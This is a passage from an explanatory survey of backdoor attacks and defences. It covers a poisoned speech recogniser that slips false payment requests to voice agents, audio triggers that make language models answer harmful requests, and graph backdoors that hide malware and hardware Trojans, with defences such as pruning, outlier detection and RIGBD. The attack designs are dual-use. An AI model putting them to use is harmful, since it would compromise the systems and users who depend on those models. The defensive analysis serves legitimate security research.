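These percentages count only transcripts that contained the false request. Multiplying them by the insertion rate gives an estimate of how often the victim's speech would lead to a transfer. The estimate is about 77% for Whisper-medium with Claude Opus (0.932 × 0.823) and about 38% for the Qwen model with Claude Haiku, the lowest of the eight combinations.

The paper's abstract gives figures of 96.9% for altered transcripts and up to 87.5% for transfers, neither of which matches the averages in the tables. They may come from a single training run, since 87.5% is exactly 28 out of 32. GPT-4o's results with Whisper-medium had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer agents may respond differently.

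The false request reaches the agent as part of the user's own message, so the agent has little reason to distrust it. Asking the user to confirm on a screen would help, but a spoken confirmation would pass through the same backdoored recogniser.

### Evidence from inside the encoder

To see what the first training phase contributes, the researchers compared the two-phase model with one trained only on the second phase, for the same total number of steps. Both models were versions of Whisper-medium with the fixed phrase as the payload. Their attack success rates were similar in this comparison, at 83.5% and 84.9%. But the two-phase model had no false positives, compared with 2.5% for the one-phase model, and its word error rate on LibriSpeech was 4.2% rather than 5.4%.

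A linear probe could separate the victim from other speakers with about 98% accuracy in the last encoder layer of both models, but this information was much more prominent in the two-phase model. There, whether the speaker was the victim accounted for 72% of the variation along the direction in which the model's representations varied most, compared with less than 1% in the one-phase model.

A probe can't show whether the backdoor depends on the information it finds, so the researchers used activation patching, which copies a layer's outputs from one model into another while both process the same recording. They chose 16 clips of the victim that activated the backdoor in the two-phase model but not in the one-phase model. When they copied the outputs of one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model, it wrote "I am hacked" for 12 of the 16 clips. Copying any layer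 from the seventh onward in the opposite direction stopped the backdoor from working. The two-phase backdoor therefore depends on what the encoder represents about the speaker.

### Noise, telephones and retraining

The backdoor on Whisper-medium still worked under moderate distortion. The success rate for Judi Dench's voice fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise 10 decibels below the speech, and to 83.5% with a simulated reverberation time of 0.3 seconds. That reverberation is fairly mild, shorter than in any of the five rooms in the TrojanRoom experiments.

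Limiting the audio to the telephone band of 300 to 3,400 Hz lowered the average success rate to 53.2%. The standard deviation across three runs was 49 points, so the backdoor must have worked nearly always in one run and almost never in another. Zhou and colleagues found that the frequencies from 1 to 8 kHz carry the most information about who is speaking. A telephone removes more than half of that range, which helps explain the drop. A classifier identified 100 English speakers with 89% accuracy using only the band from 4 to 8 kHz.

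Fine-tuning Whisper-medium on clean recordings from the European Parliament cut the backdoor's success rate from 55% to 2.3% for Dev Patel and from 66% to zero for Naomi Watts. The clean data didn't have to include the victim's voice, so a company that adapts Whisper to its own recordings might remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

The same training was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. The success rate fell from 42% to 19% for Dev Patel and from 51% to 46% for Naomi Watts. The rate reached zero for both only when the clean data included their own speech.

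The researchers also tested software that disguises voices. One method alters the resonances that make a voice distinctive, and another regenerates the words in a different voice. On Whisper-medium, the first reduced the attack's success rate to 7.3% or less and the second to almost zero. But when the attacker included disguised recordings of the victim in training, the success rates rose to between 53% and 99%. The study gives no false-positive rate for other people's disguised speech, so the model may have learned to respond to the disguise and not only to the victim.

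A simpler check would be to transcribe recordings of a likely victim with both the suspect model and an unrelated one, and compare the transcripts. The recordings would have to include the voice of the person the backdoor targets, so the check is easier for a company worried about its chief executive than for a developer with millions of users.

### Which features of sound work as triggers

An attacker can also use the trigger themselves to get an audio language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested five kinds of trigger on three models, MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. They altered 5% of a training set of spoken harmful requests so that the model learned to answer requests that had the trigger and refuse the rest.

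The table shows averages for the three models. The last column gives the success rate after Bartolini and colleagues used Silero, a voice activity detector, to remove the parts without speech.

| Trigger | Harmful requests answered with the trigger | Harmful requests refused without it | Answered with the trigger, after the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 99.3% | 76.3% |
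| Background noise | 88.7% | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 98.9% | 41.7% |
| Changed volume | 4.9% | 89.6% | 4.5% |

Qwen2-Audio answered every request that contained the speed trigger. In Billa's tests, the same model had recognised sarcasm in television dialogue only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model can therefore learn a trigger based on how people speak even if it interprets such cues poorly.

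Volume probably fails as a trigger because software often evens it out before the model processes the audio, a step that also defeated the SCALE-UP detector. Lin and colleagues conclude only that the encoders are less sensitive to volume. The accent result is harder to explain. *Beyond Transcription* identified accents with 97% accuracy from the Whisper encoder that Qwen2-Audio uses, yet the accent trigger worked only 34% of the time on Qwen2-Audio, compared with 78% on MiniCPM-o. Information that a probe can easily detect evidently doesn't always make a good trigger.

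The accent results were even weaker on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The models refused only 55% of requests without the accent and answered 53% with it, so they were almost as likely to answer without the accent as with it. The poisoning had mainly weakened their refusals. The speed trigger worked much better on this set, with 98% of requests refused without it and 99% answered with it.

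The emotion trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three models, even when the attacker altered only 3% of the training examples. However, Lin and colleagues describe this trigger as a quiet signal added to the speech, so the result may not apply to someone who speaks angrily or sadly. They also found that a poisoned model's training loss stayed close to a clean model's, so a developer who watched only the loss would be unlikely to notice the attack.

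Their other defence, Fine-Mixing, combines the weights of the backdoored model with those of a clean one. On Qwen2-Audio, it stopped the emotion and noise triggers completely, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time. On MiniCPM-o, it stopped the emotion trigger, but the speed and noise triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. Fine-Mixing made Qwen2.5-Omni give invented or irrelevant answers, and the model then correctly refused at most 22% of harmful requests.

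### Encoder, connector or language model

Developers often build an audio language model from parts that other people trained, so it matters which part contains the backdoor. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, tested this on a model with three trainable parts: the encoder, the connector, and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust an otherwise fixed language model).

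The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 0.22 seconds, as loud as the speech. One click was enough to make the model label any emotion as "angry". Replacing a transcript with "This is a malicious sentence" required a click about once a second throughout the recording. The researchers then varied which parts of the model they trained on poisoned data.

| Parts trained on poisoned data | Other parts | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
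|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Connector and adapters | Clean encoder, fixed | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Encoder only | Clean, fixed | 95.9% | 100% |
| Connector only | Clean, fixed | 59.0% | 95.9% |
| Adapters only | Clean, fixed | 0% | 49.6% |
| Encoder, reused from the first row | Trained again on clean data | 0% | 99.9% |
| Connector, reused from the first row | Trained again on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
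| Adapters, reused from the first row | Trained again on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

Only the encoder could learn both backdoors well by itself, but the connector and adapters together could learn them without it. The last two emotion figures are close to the 13.8% of recordings that a clean model wrongly labelled "angry", so those backdoors had mostly disappeared. In a revised version of the study, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2026), Fortier and colleagues report lower success rates for emotion, 90.1% when they poisoned only the encoder and 63.5% when they reused a poisoned one. The transcription backdoor still did not survive reuse.

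The two tasks probably differ because an attack on emotion recognition can work by making the encoder's output for speech with clicks resemble its output for angry speech, which any connector trained on clean data will pass on. An attack that produces a particular sentence needs encoder output that fits one connector and one set of adapters, so it stops working once a developer replaces these and trains the new ones on clean data. FAB avoids this problem because it only has to make the adapted model fail.

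A downloaded encoder is therefore the part most worth checking or retraining. In the 2025 version of the study, the backdoor still had a success rate of 95.4% after the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers were retrained on clean emotion recordings. Retraining all 24 layers reduced the rate to 19.1% without lowering accuracy. This is surprising because the attack had changed only the last 15 layers. Retraining the earlier layers may have altered the signal that the later ones had learned to respond to.

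Retraining on a different emotion dataset also removed the backdoor, even when it changed only the last 15 layers. However, accuracy on the original dataset fell to between 21% and 23%, so this works only for a developer who no longer needs the original task.

Replacing or retraining these parts may not help if the backdoor is somewhere else. *TrojanWave* (Hanif, Agro and colleagues, 2025) puts one in learned prompts, which are sets of numbers that developers add to a model's input to adapt it to a task. The paper's defence cleans the prompts and leaves the model unchanged.

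## Small subgraphs as triggers in models that classify whole graphs

The trigger is usually a small group of nodes connected in a certain way, sometimes with certain features. Attackers use a pattern of connections because a graph has no fixed positions like the start of a recording or the corner of a picture, and one graph may have ten nodes while another has a thousand. The classifier summarises the whole graph, so the pattern can go almost anywhere.

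What the attacker has to change in the real world depends on what the graph represents.

| Input | Nodes | Edges | What the changed graph must still describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Atoms | Bonds | A compound that can exist |
| Program | Functions | Calls from one function to another | A program that still runs |
| Circuit design | Signals and operations | Flow of data | A circuit that still does its job |
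| Social media account | The account and its contacts | Who follows whom | Links that someone can create |

Most experiments edit the graph directly and don't check the last column.

### A random subgraph

In one of the first attacks on graph models, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, used a random subgraph as the trigger. The attacker chooses its number of nodes t and its density ρ, the share of node pairs that an edge joins:

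ρ = 2e / (t(t − 1))

where e is the number of edges. Five nodes form ten pairs, so a density of 0.8 means eight edges. The method joins each pair with a probability of 0.8, so eight is the average and not a fixed number. Joining every pair would be simpler but easier to detect.

To poison a graph, the attacker picks five of its nodes at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. The nodes' edges to the rest of the graph stay the same. For example, if the five nodes have three edges among them and two of these are also among the trigger's eight edges, the attacker deletes one edge and adds six. The attacker then gives the graph the target label. Once the model is in use, the attacker inserts the trigger in the same way into any graph they want the model to misclassify.

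Zhang and colleagues tested this on three datasets. Each Bitcoin graph shows a transaction and the transactions it exchanged money with, and the target label was "legitimate". Each Twitter graph shows an account and its contacts, and the target label was "genuine". COLLAB's graphs show researchers and their co-authors, and are classified by field of physics. The trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph and a density of 0.8, and 5% of the training graphs were poisoned. The last four rows count only test graphs that don't belong to the target class.

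| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Clean accuracy, clean model | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Given the target label: clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Clean model, trigger | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
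| Backdoored model, trigger | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The models made many mistakes even without an attack. The clean model classified 40% of illicit Bitcoin transactions as legitimate, so the attack raised the error rate there by 38 percentage points, compared with 63 on Twitter. The triggers were also not very small. On Twitter, the attacker had to arrange about 62 links among 13 accounts.

Larger triggers, denser triggers and higher poisoning rates increased the success rate. With a trigger 30% of the average graph's size, the success rate on Twitter reached 90%. Random subgraphs worked better than ones generated to resemble natural networks, probably because the model could distinguish them more easily from the rest of the graph. The success rate dipped when the trigger was exactly as dense as the average graph, probably for the same reason. Motif-Backdoor, an attack described in *Fine-tuning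 is Not Fine* (2025), instead chooses a trigger by counting the small patterns that recur in the data.

The trigger's position mattered on the Twitter dataset but made little difference on the other two. On Twitter, the attack's success rate was 82% when the trigger was placed on random nodes and 68% when it was placed on the best-connected nodes. The rate was only 28% on a group of nodes that was already densely connected, because the trigger changed little there.

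When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random trigger for every Twitter graph, the success rate was still 81%, so the model may not have learned one exact subgraph. They suggest that the triggers were structurally similar or even identical. Identical triggers are likely with three nodes but very unlikely with 13. Each node's only feature in these experiments was its number of edges, so the model may have learned to respond to a group of nodes with unusually many edges. If so, some ordinary graphs could also activate the backdoor.

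### A defence with a guarantee

Searching for dense groups of nodes did not work as a defence. Even when Zhang and colleagues gave the search the trigger's size, it found the trigger in at most 13% of the graphs. They then tried randomized subsampling, which can guarantee that a small trigger won't change the prediction.

The defender makes 100 copies of each incoming graph. Each copy keeps a random 10% of the node pairs as they were, joined or not, and loses the edges between all other pairs. The model classifies every copy, and the most common label wins. Let p be the share of copies that vote for the winning label, and q the share that contain none of the pairs the trigger could change. The trigger can then change at most 1 − q of the votes, so the winner keeps its majority if p − (1 − q) > 0.5, or

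q > 1.5 − p

A graph of 63 nodes has 1,953 pairs of nodes, and each copy keeps 196 of them. A three-node trigger can change three pairs, and about 73% of copies contain none of them. With four nodes, the trigger can change six pairs, and only about 53% of copies contain none of them. Even if all 100 copies agree, sampling error means the defender can only be confident that p is at least 0.933, so q must be above 0.567. The guarantee therefore covers triggers of up to three nodes, far fewer than the 13 in the attack.

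The defence can help even where its guarantee doesn't apply. Against the 13-node trigger on Twitter, it lowered the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points and accuracy by only two. But against a trigger 30% of the average graph's size, it lowered the success rate by less than one point. The developer also has to train the model on thinned-out graphs, because a model trained on whole graphs had a clean accuracy of only 48% when it voted on the copies.

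### GTA: a trigger fitted to each graph

Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, trained a generator that designs a different trigger for each graph. As in FAB, the attacker publishes a pre-trained model f without knowing how victims will adapt it. The attack, called GTA, therefore works on the summary that f produces for each graph. It uses two losses:

attack loss = average of ‖f(graph with trigger) − f(graph from the target class)‖

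retention loss = average of ‖f(clean graph) − f₀(clean graph)‖

Here f₀ is the original model. A low attack loss means that triggered graphs resemble the target class, and a low retention loss means that clean graphs look the same as before. The optimization is nested because the attacker looks for the trigger g that gives the lowest attack loss on the model that training with g would produce.

minimise over g: attack loss(θ*(g), g), where θ*(g) = the weights θ that minimise the retention loss

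Solving this exactly would require retraining the model after every small change to the trigger. GTA instead alternates between updating the model with the trigger fixed and updating the generator, taking into account how the model would change in its next training step. It is unclear how the model learns to respond to the trigger, because the published retention loss doesn't contain the trigger and the original model already minimises it. The actual training presumably also rewards the model for responding to the trigger.

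The generator computes a list of numbers for each of a few nodes in the graph, reflecting the node's features and surroundings. It joins two nodes if the cosine similarity of their lists, after a learned transformation, is at least 0.5. For example, if three nodes have the transformed lists (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the similarity is 0.8 for the first and second, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third, so the trigger is a chain with the second node in the middle. The generator also gives each node new features. A search then finds the part of the graph that needs the fewest edge changes to match the trigger. Generation and search repeat because the best trigger and the best place for it depend on each other.

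Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two fixed triggers, one fully connected and the other with optimised edges and features. All the triggers had three nodes, and the attacker had 1% of the data for the victim's task.

| Task | Fully connected trigger | Optimised fixed trigger | GTA | Accuracy lost with GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs, malicious or not | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 0 points |
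| Molecules, active or not | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.4 points |
| Molecules, toxic or not | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| Molecules, toxic or not, using a public pre-trained model | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 0.1 points |

The graphs of Windows programs had 606 nodes on average, and changing three was enough to hide malware. Fitting the trigger to each graph also defeated Neural Cleanse, which could not distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, probably because the smallest change that works differs from graph to graph. STRIP is hard to apply because there is no obvious way to blend two graphs.

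GTA did much worse when the attacker could only poison the data. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) compared GTA with the random subgraph and with the paper's own attack, TRAP, at a poisoning rate of 5%. TRAP trains a substitute model, uses it to estimate which edges, if added or removed, would move a graph furthest towards the target label, and changes the top five.

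| Dataset | Random subgraph | GTA | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 83.6% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Fingerprints | 29.6% | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| Proteins | 33.3% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| Windows programs | 49.1% | 11.8% | 75.9% |

The comparison puts the random subgraph at a disadvantage because it had five nodes in every dataset. The Windows graphs here averaged 782 nodes, so the 20% rule used by Zhang and colleagues would have produced a subgraph of about 157 nodes. GTA's success rate on Windows programs fell from 100% to 12%, which suggests that much of its effectiveness comes from control over the model.

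### Changing features but not edges

Where changing an edge would be conspicuous or impossible, an attacker can change only the nodes' features. ABARC, by Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, picks 20% of a graph's nodes at random and gives them all the same features. Each new value starts at the graph's average and rises as far as three constraints allow:

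1. The features of the whole graph must stay similar to the originals, with a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.5.
2. The new value must lie within the range found in the data.
3. It must be the right kind of number, so an atomic number has to be whole.

On graphs of molecules, proteins and fingerprints, ABARC succeeded at least 96.4% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.64 points. Dong and colleagues then tested a defence that makes random copies of each graph, deletes 40% of the nodes, blanks 40% of the remaining features and takes a vote. ABARC still succeeded 94–98% of the time, compared with 71–89% for GTA and 61–78% for the random subgraph. This is probably because ABARC changes more nodes. It changes eight nodes in an average protein graph of 39, and about five of them remain in each copy. With a three-node trigger, all three nodes remain in only about one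 copy in five.

These constraints make the numbers plausible but don't ensure that the molecule is. In the paper's example, the attack changes two of ten atoms, and both end up as carbon (atomic number 6) with a valence of one and the same coordinates. Carbon normally forms four bonds, and two atoms can't occupy the same point. A check for outliers would miss the change, but a chemist or chemistry software could find it.

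### From a changed graph to a working program

To test whether GTA works on inputs that are not themselves graphs, Xi and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious Android apps. They converted each app into a graph of its function calls, inserted the trigger and converted the result back into an app. They preserved every original call and added only calls that do nothing, so that the app would still work. When the detector also used features such as how often a function executes certain instructions, they could increase these counts but not reduce them.

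| What the attacker could change | Success with working apps | Success with unrestricted graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| Calls and features | 96.2% | 100% |

The researchers installed the altered apps on a device, ran the changed functions, and found no crashes. Keeping the apps working therefore reduced the attack's success by less than four percentage points, although the dataset had only 211 apps. The researchers concede that someone who decompiles an app could find and remove the empty calls.

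Triggers are easy to add to real programs because code can contain parts that do nothing. Xi and colleagues note that it is hard to verify whether a given molecular graph corresponds to a real compound, and that people can't readily alter their fingerprints. The high success rates on molecules and fingerprints therefore apply only to edited graphs, not to physical compounds or fingers. In a social network, an attacker may control only a few accounts, and other users can break up the trigger by changing their links.

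### Hiding a malicious circuit

Chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms, and a dishonest supplier can include a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip. The tool GNN4TJ converts a design's code into a graph and classifies the graph as containing a Trojan or not. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) put a backdoor into this tool. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists *PoisonedGNN* as the first backdoor attack on a physical system that uses graph neural networks.

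A random subgraph would not work as a trigger in a circuit. When Alrahis and colleagues used one to rewire a small test circuit, the result broke the rules of circuit design, which forbid, for example, two components from driving the same wire. The trigger also has to pass coverage tests, in which engineers simulate the design and look for code that never runs or signals that never change. Adding a constant and then subtracting it preserves the result, but in their example only one of eight bits ever changed, which could look suspicious.

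The trigger flips every bit of a signal an even number of times. Flipping 00000101 gives 11111010, and flipping that restores the original. All the bits change during simulation, but the circuit works as before. The chain of flips sits between the circuit and its output, so simply cutting it out disconnects the design.

The attacker has to provide three things:

1. A useful circuit design with a working Trojan in it.
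2. A trigger added to that design, with a check that the circuit still gives the same results.
3. A detector trained on circuits with the trigger and the label "Trojan-free", which is still accurate enough for the chip company to accept.

The first two are the supplier's job, and the third requires control of the detector's training. The attack therefore needs a dishonest supplier and a dishonest training company to work together, or one organisation to do both jobs.

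With a trigger 20% of the circuit's size, the attack hid the Trojan 83% of the time on average, and with a 30% trigger it always did. But the backdoored detector's average accuracy on circuits without the trigger was 57% with the smaller trigger and 65% with the larger one, compared with 82.5% for clean detectors. A company that tested the detector properly would probably reject it. The evidence is also thin, because the three test sets contained five, five and eight circuits, so a single circuit could change a result by up to 20 points. The largest circuit, which encrypts data, had about 14,000 nodes, so a 20% trigger would add about 2,800. Engineers who read the code might well notice that it repeatedly flips the same bits.

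The attack worked better on GNN4IP, a tool that compares two circuits to detect stolen designs. With a trigger of 20% and a poisoning rate of 20%, GNN4IP missed every stolen design, and its accuracy on clean pairs stayed at 100%. But the 2,701 pairs came from variants of only three circuits, so the results may not apply to unfamiliar designs.

In their follow-up, *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023) left the Trojan detector clean and added a second network to detect the trigger. The combined system reports a Trojan only if the first network detects one and the second detects no trigger. With a 50% trigger, it hid every Trojan and was otherwise as accurate as the clean detector, though they call that size "considerably large". A customer who receives and inspects the model could also notice the extra network, so the attack suits a provider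 that runs the detector on its own servers.

Alrahis and colleagues tested random subsampling as a defence, combining the detector's votes on small random pieces of each circuit. This backfired because the pieces didn't contain the Trojans, so the detector classified every circuit as safe. Retraining on clean circuits for the full original number of rounds removed the backdoor for two of the three test circuits, but a company able to do that would have had little need for an outside trainer. Retraining for a quarter as many rounds had no effect on any of the three.

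The most promising defence is for a company to simplify each design before checking it, using the software that turns designs into chip layouts. This software deletes pairs of flips that cancel out, so it would remove the trigger and leave the Trojan for the detector to find. When Alrahis and colleagues ran designs with and without the trigger through it, the resulting circuits were identical, which also means that the trigger is absent from the finished chip. The detector would probably have to be trained on simplified circuits too, and the researchers did not test how well it would then perform. They also warn that an attacker might design a trigger that the software does not remove.

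## Backdoors in models that classify the nodes of a network

A node classifier labels the nodes of one large graph, instead of labelling each of many small graphs as a whole. The nodes might be papers that cite one another, members of a social network or accounts that exchange payments. The prediction for a node also depends on its neighbours, so an attacker can change a node's predicted label by attaching a few new nodes to it, without altering the node itself.

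Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, point out that attackers rarely control existing accounts but can create fake ones and link them to a target. Attackers may also be able to influence labels, for example when a platform takes them from user reports. To plant a backdoor, the attacker attaches triggers to some nodes in the training graph and gives those nodes the target label. Later, the attacker attaches a trigger to any node they want the model to misclassify, including accounts that joined after training.

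Most of the experiments use the same four datasets:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (research papers and citations) | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 |
| Pubmed (research papers and citations) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 |
| Flickr (images with shared properties) | 89,250 | 899,756 | 7 |
| OGB-arxiv (computer science papers and citations) | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 |

Researchers usually hide a fifth of the nodes during training. They attach three-node triggers to half of these nodes to measure the attack success rate, and use the other half to measure clean accuracy.

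### How three new nodes change a prediction

Suppose account T is linked to two others, P and Q, and each of the three starts with the number −1. At each step, the model replaces every account's number with the average of that number and the numbers of the accounts linked to it. It labels an account "genuine" if its final number is above zero and "fraudulent" otherwise. The attacker creates accounts G1, G2 and G3, each starting with the number 5, links all three to one another and links G1 to T.

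| Node | Neighbours | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | P, Q, G1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P and Q | T | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| G1 | T, G2, G3 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| G2 and G3 | G1 and each other | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

With the trigger, T ends at 0.5 and is labelled genuine, whereas it would otherwise stay at −1. G2 and G3 are two edges away from T, so they affect it only in the second step, through G1. P and Q also move towards zero but keep their label. An attacker may want to change such nearby nodes too. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, the node-level version of GTA, the attack that generates a trigger for each input, is meant to change every node the trigger can reach.

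If the new accounts hold the number x, T's final number is (x − 3)/4, so x has to be above 3. If T had ten ordinary contacts instead of two, x would have to be above 13.4. Real models have many features per node and learn how much weight to give each one, so poisoned training examples can make a model respond to a less extreme trigger. But unusual values are easier for a model to learn, which helps explain why early triggers stood out.

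Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, give a general formula for the change in a target node, leaving out the network's non-linear functions:

change = Σ (w′(u) − w(u)) · x(u) + Σ w′(u) · Δx(u)

Here x(u) holds the original features of node u, and Δx(u) is any change the attacker makes to them. The weights w(u) and w′(u) measure how strongly node u contributes to the target before and after the attack. New nodes and edges affect the target through the first sum; in the example, the three new accounts have a combined weight of one quarter. If the attacker changes only features, the effect comes through the second sum.

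### Deleting links between dissimilar nodes

The random subgraph attack and GTA work on node classifiers, but they need many poisoned nodes on large graphs. When Dai and colleagues tested GTA on OGB-arxiv, it succeeded 37.4% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes and 94.8% of the time with 2,400.

These attacks also ignore homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be similar. A paper about databases mostly cites papers with similar wording, but GTA may attach nodes whose features are very different from those of their neighbours. Dai and colleagues therefore tried a defence called Prune, which deletes the 10% of edges whose nodes have the lowest cosine similarity. With 2,400 poisoned nodes, Prune reduced GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4% and clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Also discarding the labels of the nodes those edges had connected reduced the success rate to 0.04%.

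They then designed an attack, UGBA, to get past this defence. A small network generates the trigger from the target node's own features, and its training minimises

attack loss + β · Σ max(0, T − sim(u, v))

The attack loss is low when a substitute model gives triggered nodes the target label. The sum covers the edges inside the trigger and the edge that attaches it to the target node. If the threshold T is 0.8, an edge between nodes with a similarity of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.3, and a similarity of 0.8 or more adds none. The constant β sets the weight of these penalties.

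UGBA also chooses which nodes to poison. Random selection can waste triggers on several nearly identical nodes, so the attacker trains a clean model, groups the nodes of each non-target class by their internal representations and picks typical members of each group. The score for node v is

‖h(v) − centre of its group‖ + λ · (number of edges at v)

where h(v) is the node's representation. The second term steers the attacker away from well-connected nodes, because a false label there could affect many neighbours and visibly lower accuracy. The paper describes choosing the highest scores, but its reasoning calls for the lowest.

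The table shows attack success rates averaged over three types of network.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | GTA after Prune | UGBA | UGBA after Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Flickr | 80 | 88.6% | 0% | 97.4% | 90.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0% | 0% | 96.6% | 93.1% |

Clean accuracy was at most 1.4 points below that of a model without a backdoor. Only about a tenth of the nodes in OGB-arxiv have labels in training, so the 160 poisoned nodes are about 0.1% of all nodes but roughly 1% of the labelled ones.

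### Similar to a neighbour but unusual overall

Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of feature vectors, so a node with features (1, 2) and a trigger node with features (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, even if no ordinary node has values as large as 20. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's triggers are unusual in this way.

The outlier detector DOMINANT compresses a graph and then reconstructs each node's features and edges, with larger errors for unusual nodes than for ordinary ones. Removing the 3% of nodes with the largest errors reduced the attack success rate on Pubmed to zero, from 86.6% for GTA and 92.3% for UGBA, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Triggers from the random subgraph attack mostly survived because their features were drawn from the range of the clean data, but that attack succeeded only about 30% of the time even without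 the defense.

Zhang and Dai then designed DPGBA, an attack whose triggers resemble ordinary nodes. It trains a trigger generator against a detector, f, whose output is the probability that a node is real:

Σ log f(real node) + Σ log(1 − f(trigger node))

The detector is trained to raise this total and the generator is trained to lower it. The detector trains only on typical real nodes, because otherwise the generator could learn to imitate the graph's few natural outliers.

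Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn. Zhang and Dai therefore add a loss that makes the model's internal representations of triggered nodes similar to each other and to those of the target class. They also give more weight to nodes that the current triggers fail to change. The generator minimises the sum of the attack loss, the detector term and this extra loss.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | UGBA | UGBA after outlier removal | DPGBA | DPGBA after outlier removal |
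|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 95.1% | 0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 92.5% | 0% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 160 | 94.9% | 0% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 98.2% | 0% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

DPGBA lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On the two larger datasets, however, these tests used 2 to 3.5 times as many poisoned nodes as the original UGBA tests.

### Dropping edges at random

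Prune and outlier detection both examine how trigger nodes look. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes RIGBD, a defence that instead looks for nodes whose predictions change when they lose edges. If T loses its edge to G1, the trigger can no longer reach T, and T's prediction changes sharply. Losing an ordinary edge usually changes the prediction much less.

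Testing one edge at a time is slow on dense graphs, and it fails if the attacker attaches the trigger by two edges, because one of them always remains. RIGBD trains a model on the poisoned graph, then removes each edge with a probability of one half and repeats this 20 times. On average, a trigger with one attaching edge is cut off in ten of the 20 runs, and a trigger with two is cut off in five. For each node i, the defence computes

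s(i) = Σ KL(pᵢ, pᵢᵏ)

where pᵢ holds the original predicted probabilities, pᵢᵏ holds those in run k, and KL measures how much they differ.

For this test, the model ignores each node's own features and averages only those of its neighbours. If a clean node's neighbours have the numbers 2, 4 and 6, their average is 4. Removing one neighbour changes that average to 5, 4 or 3, and the mean of these three results is still 4. In the earlier example, T's neighbours have the numbers −1, −1 and 5, which average 1. Removing P or Q raises the average to 2, but removing G1 lowers it to −1 and flips the label. If the model also counted the node's own features, their weight would increase whenever the node lost neighbours, which would make clean nodes less stable.

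The defender ranks the labelled nodes by s and takes the label of the top node as the attacker's target. They then go down the list, collecting suspects, until two nodes in a row have labels other than the target.

Removing the suspected nodes from training isn't enough, because DPGBA's triggers imitate the surroundings of nodes in the target class and can fool even a model trained without them. On Cora, they fooled such a model 34.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. RIGBD therefore keeps the suspected nodes and trains the model to give them a low probability of the target label. In one test with only two runs and few removed edges, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, but this training still cut the attack success rate to 1.86%. Deleting the same suspected nodes and training normally left the rate at about 80%.

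Zhang and colleagues compared the defences on OGB-arxiv with 565 poisoned nodes:

| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UGBA | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DPGBA | 95.6% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 0% |

On all six of their datasets, RIGBD reduced the success rate to 0.34% or less and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Two later studies, one by Pan and Chen and the other by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), did not always reproduce this. The second, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, proposes a rival defence called PRAETORIAN. The table shows how often DPGBA still succeeded after RIGBD in each study.

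| Dataset | Original RIGBD study | Pan and Chen's study | PRAETORIAN study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% | 12.4% | 75.5% |
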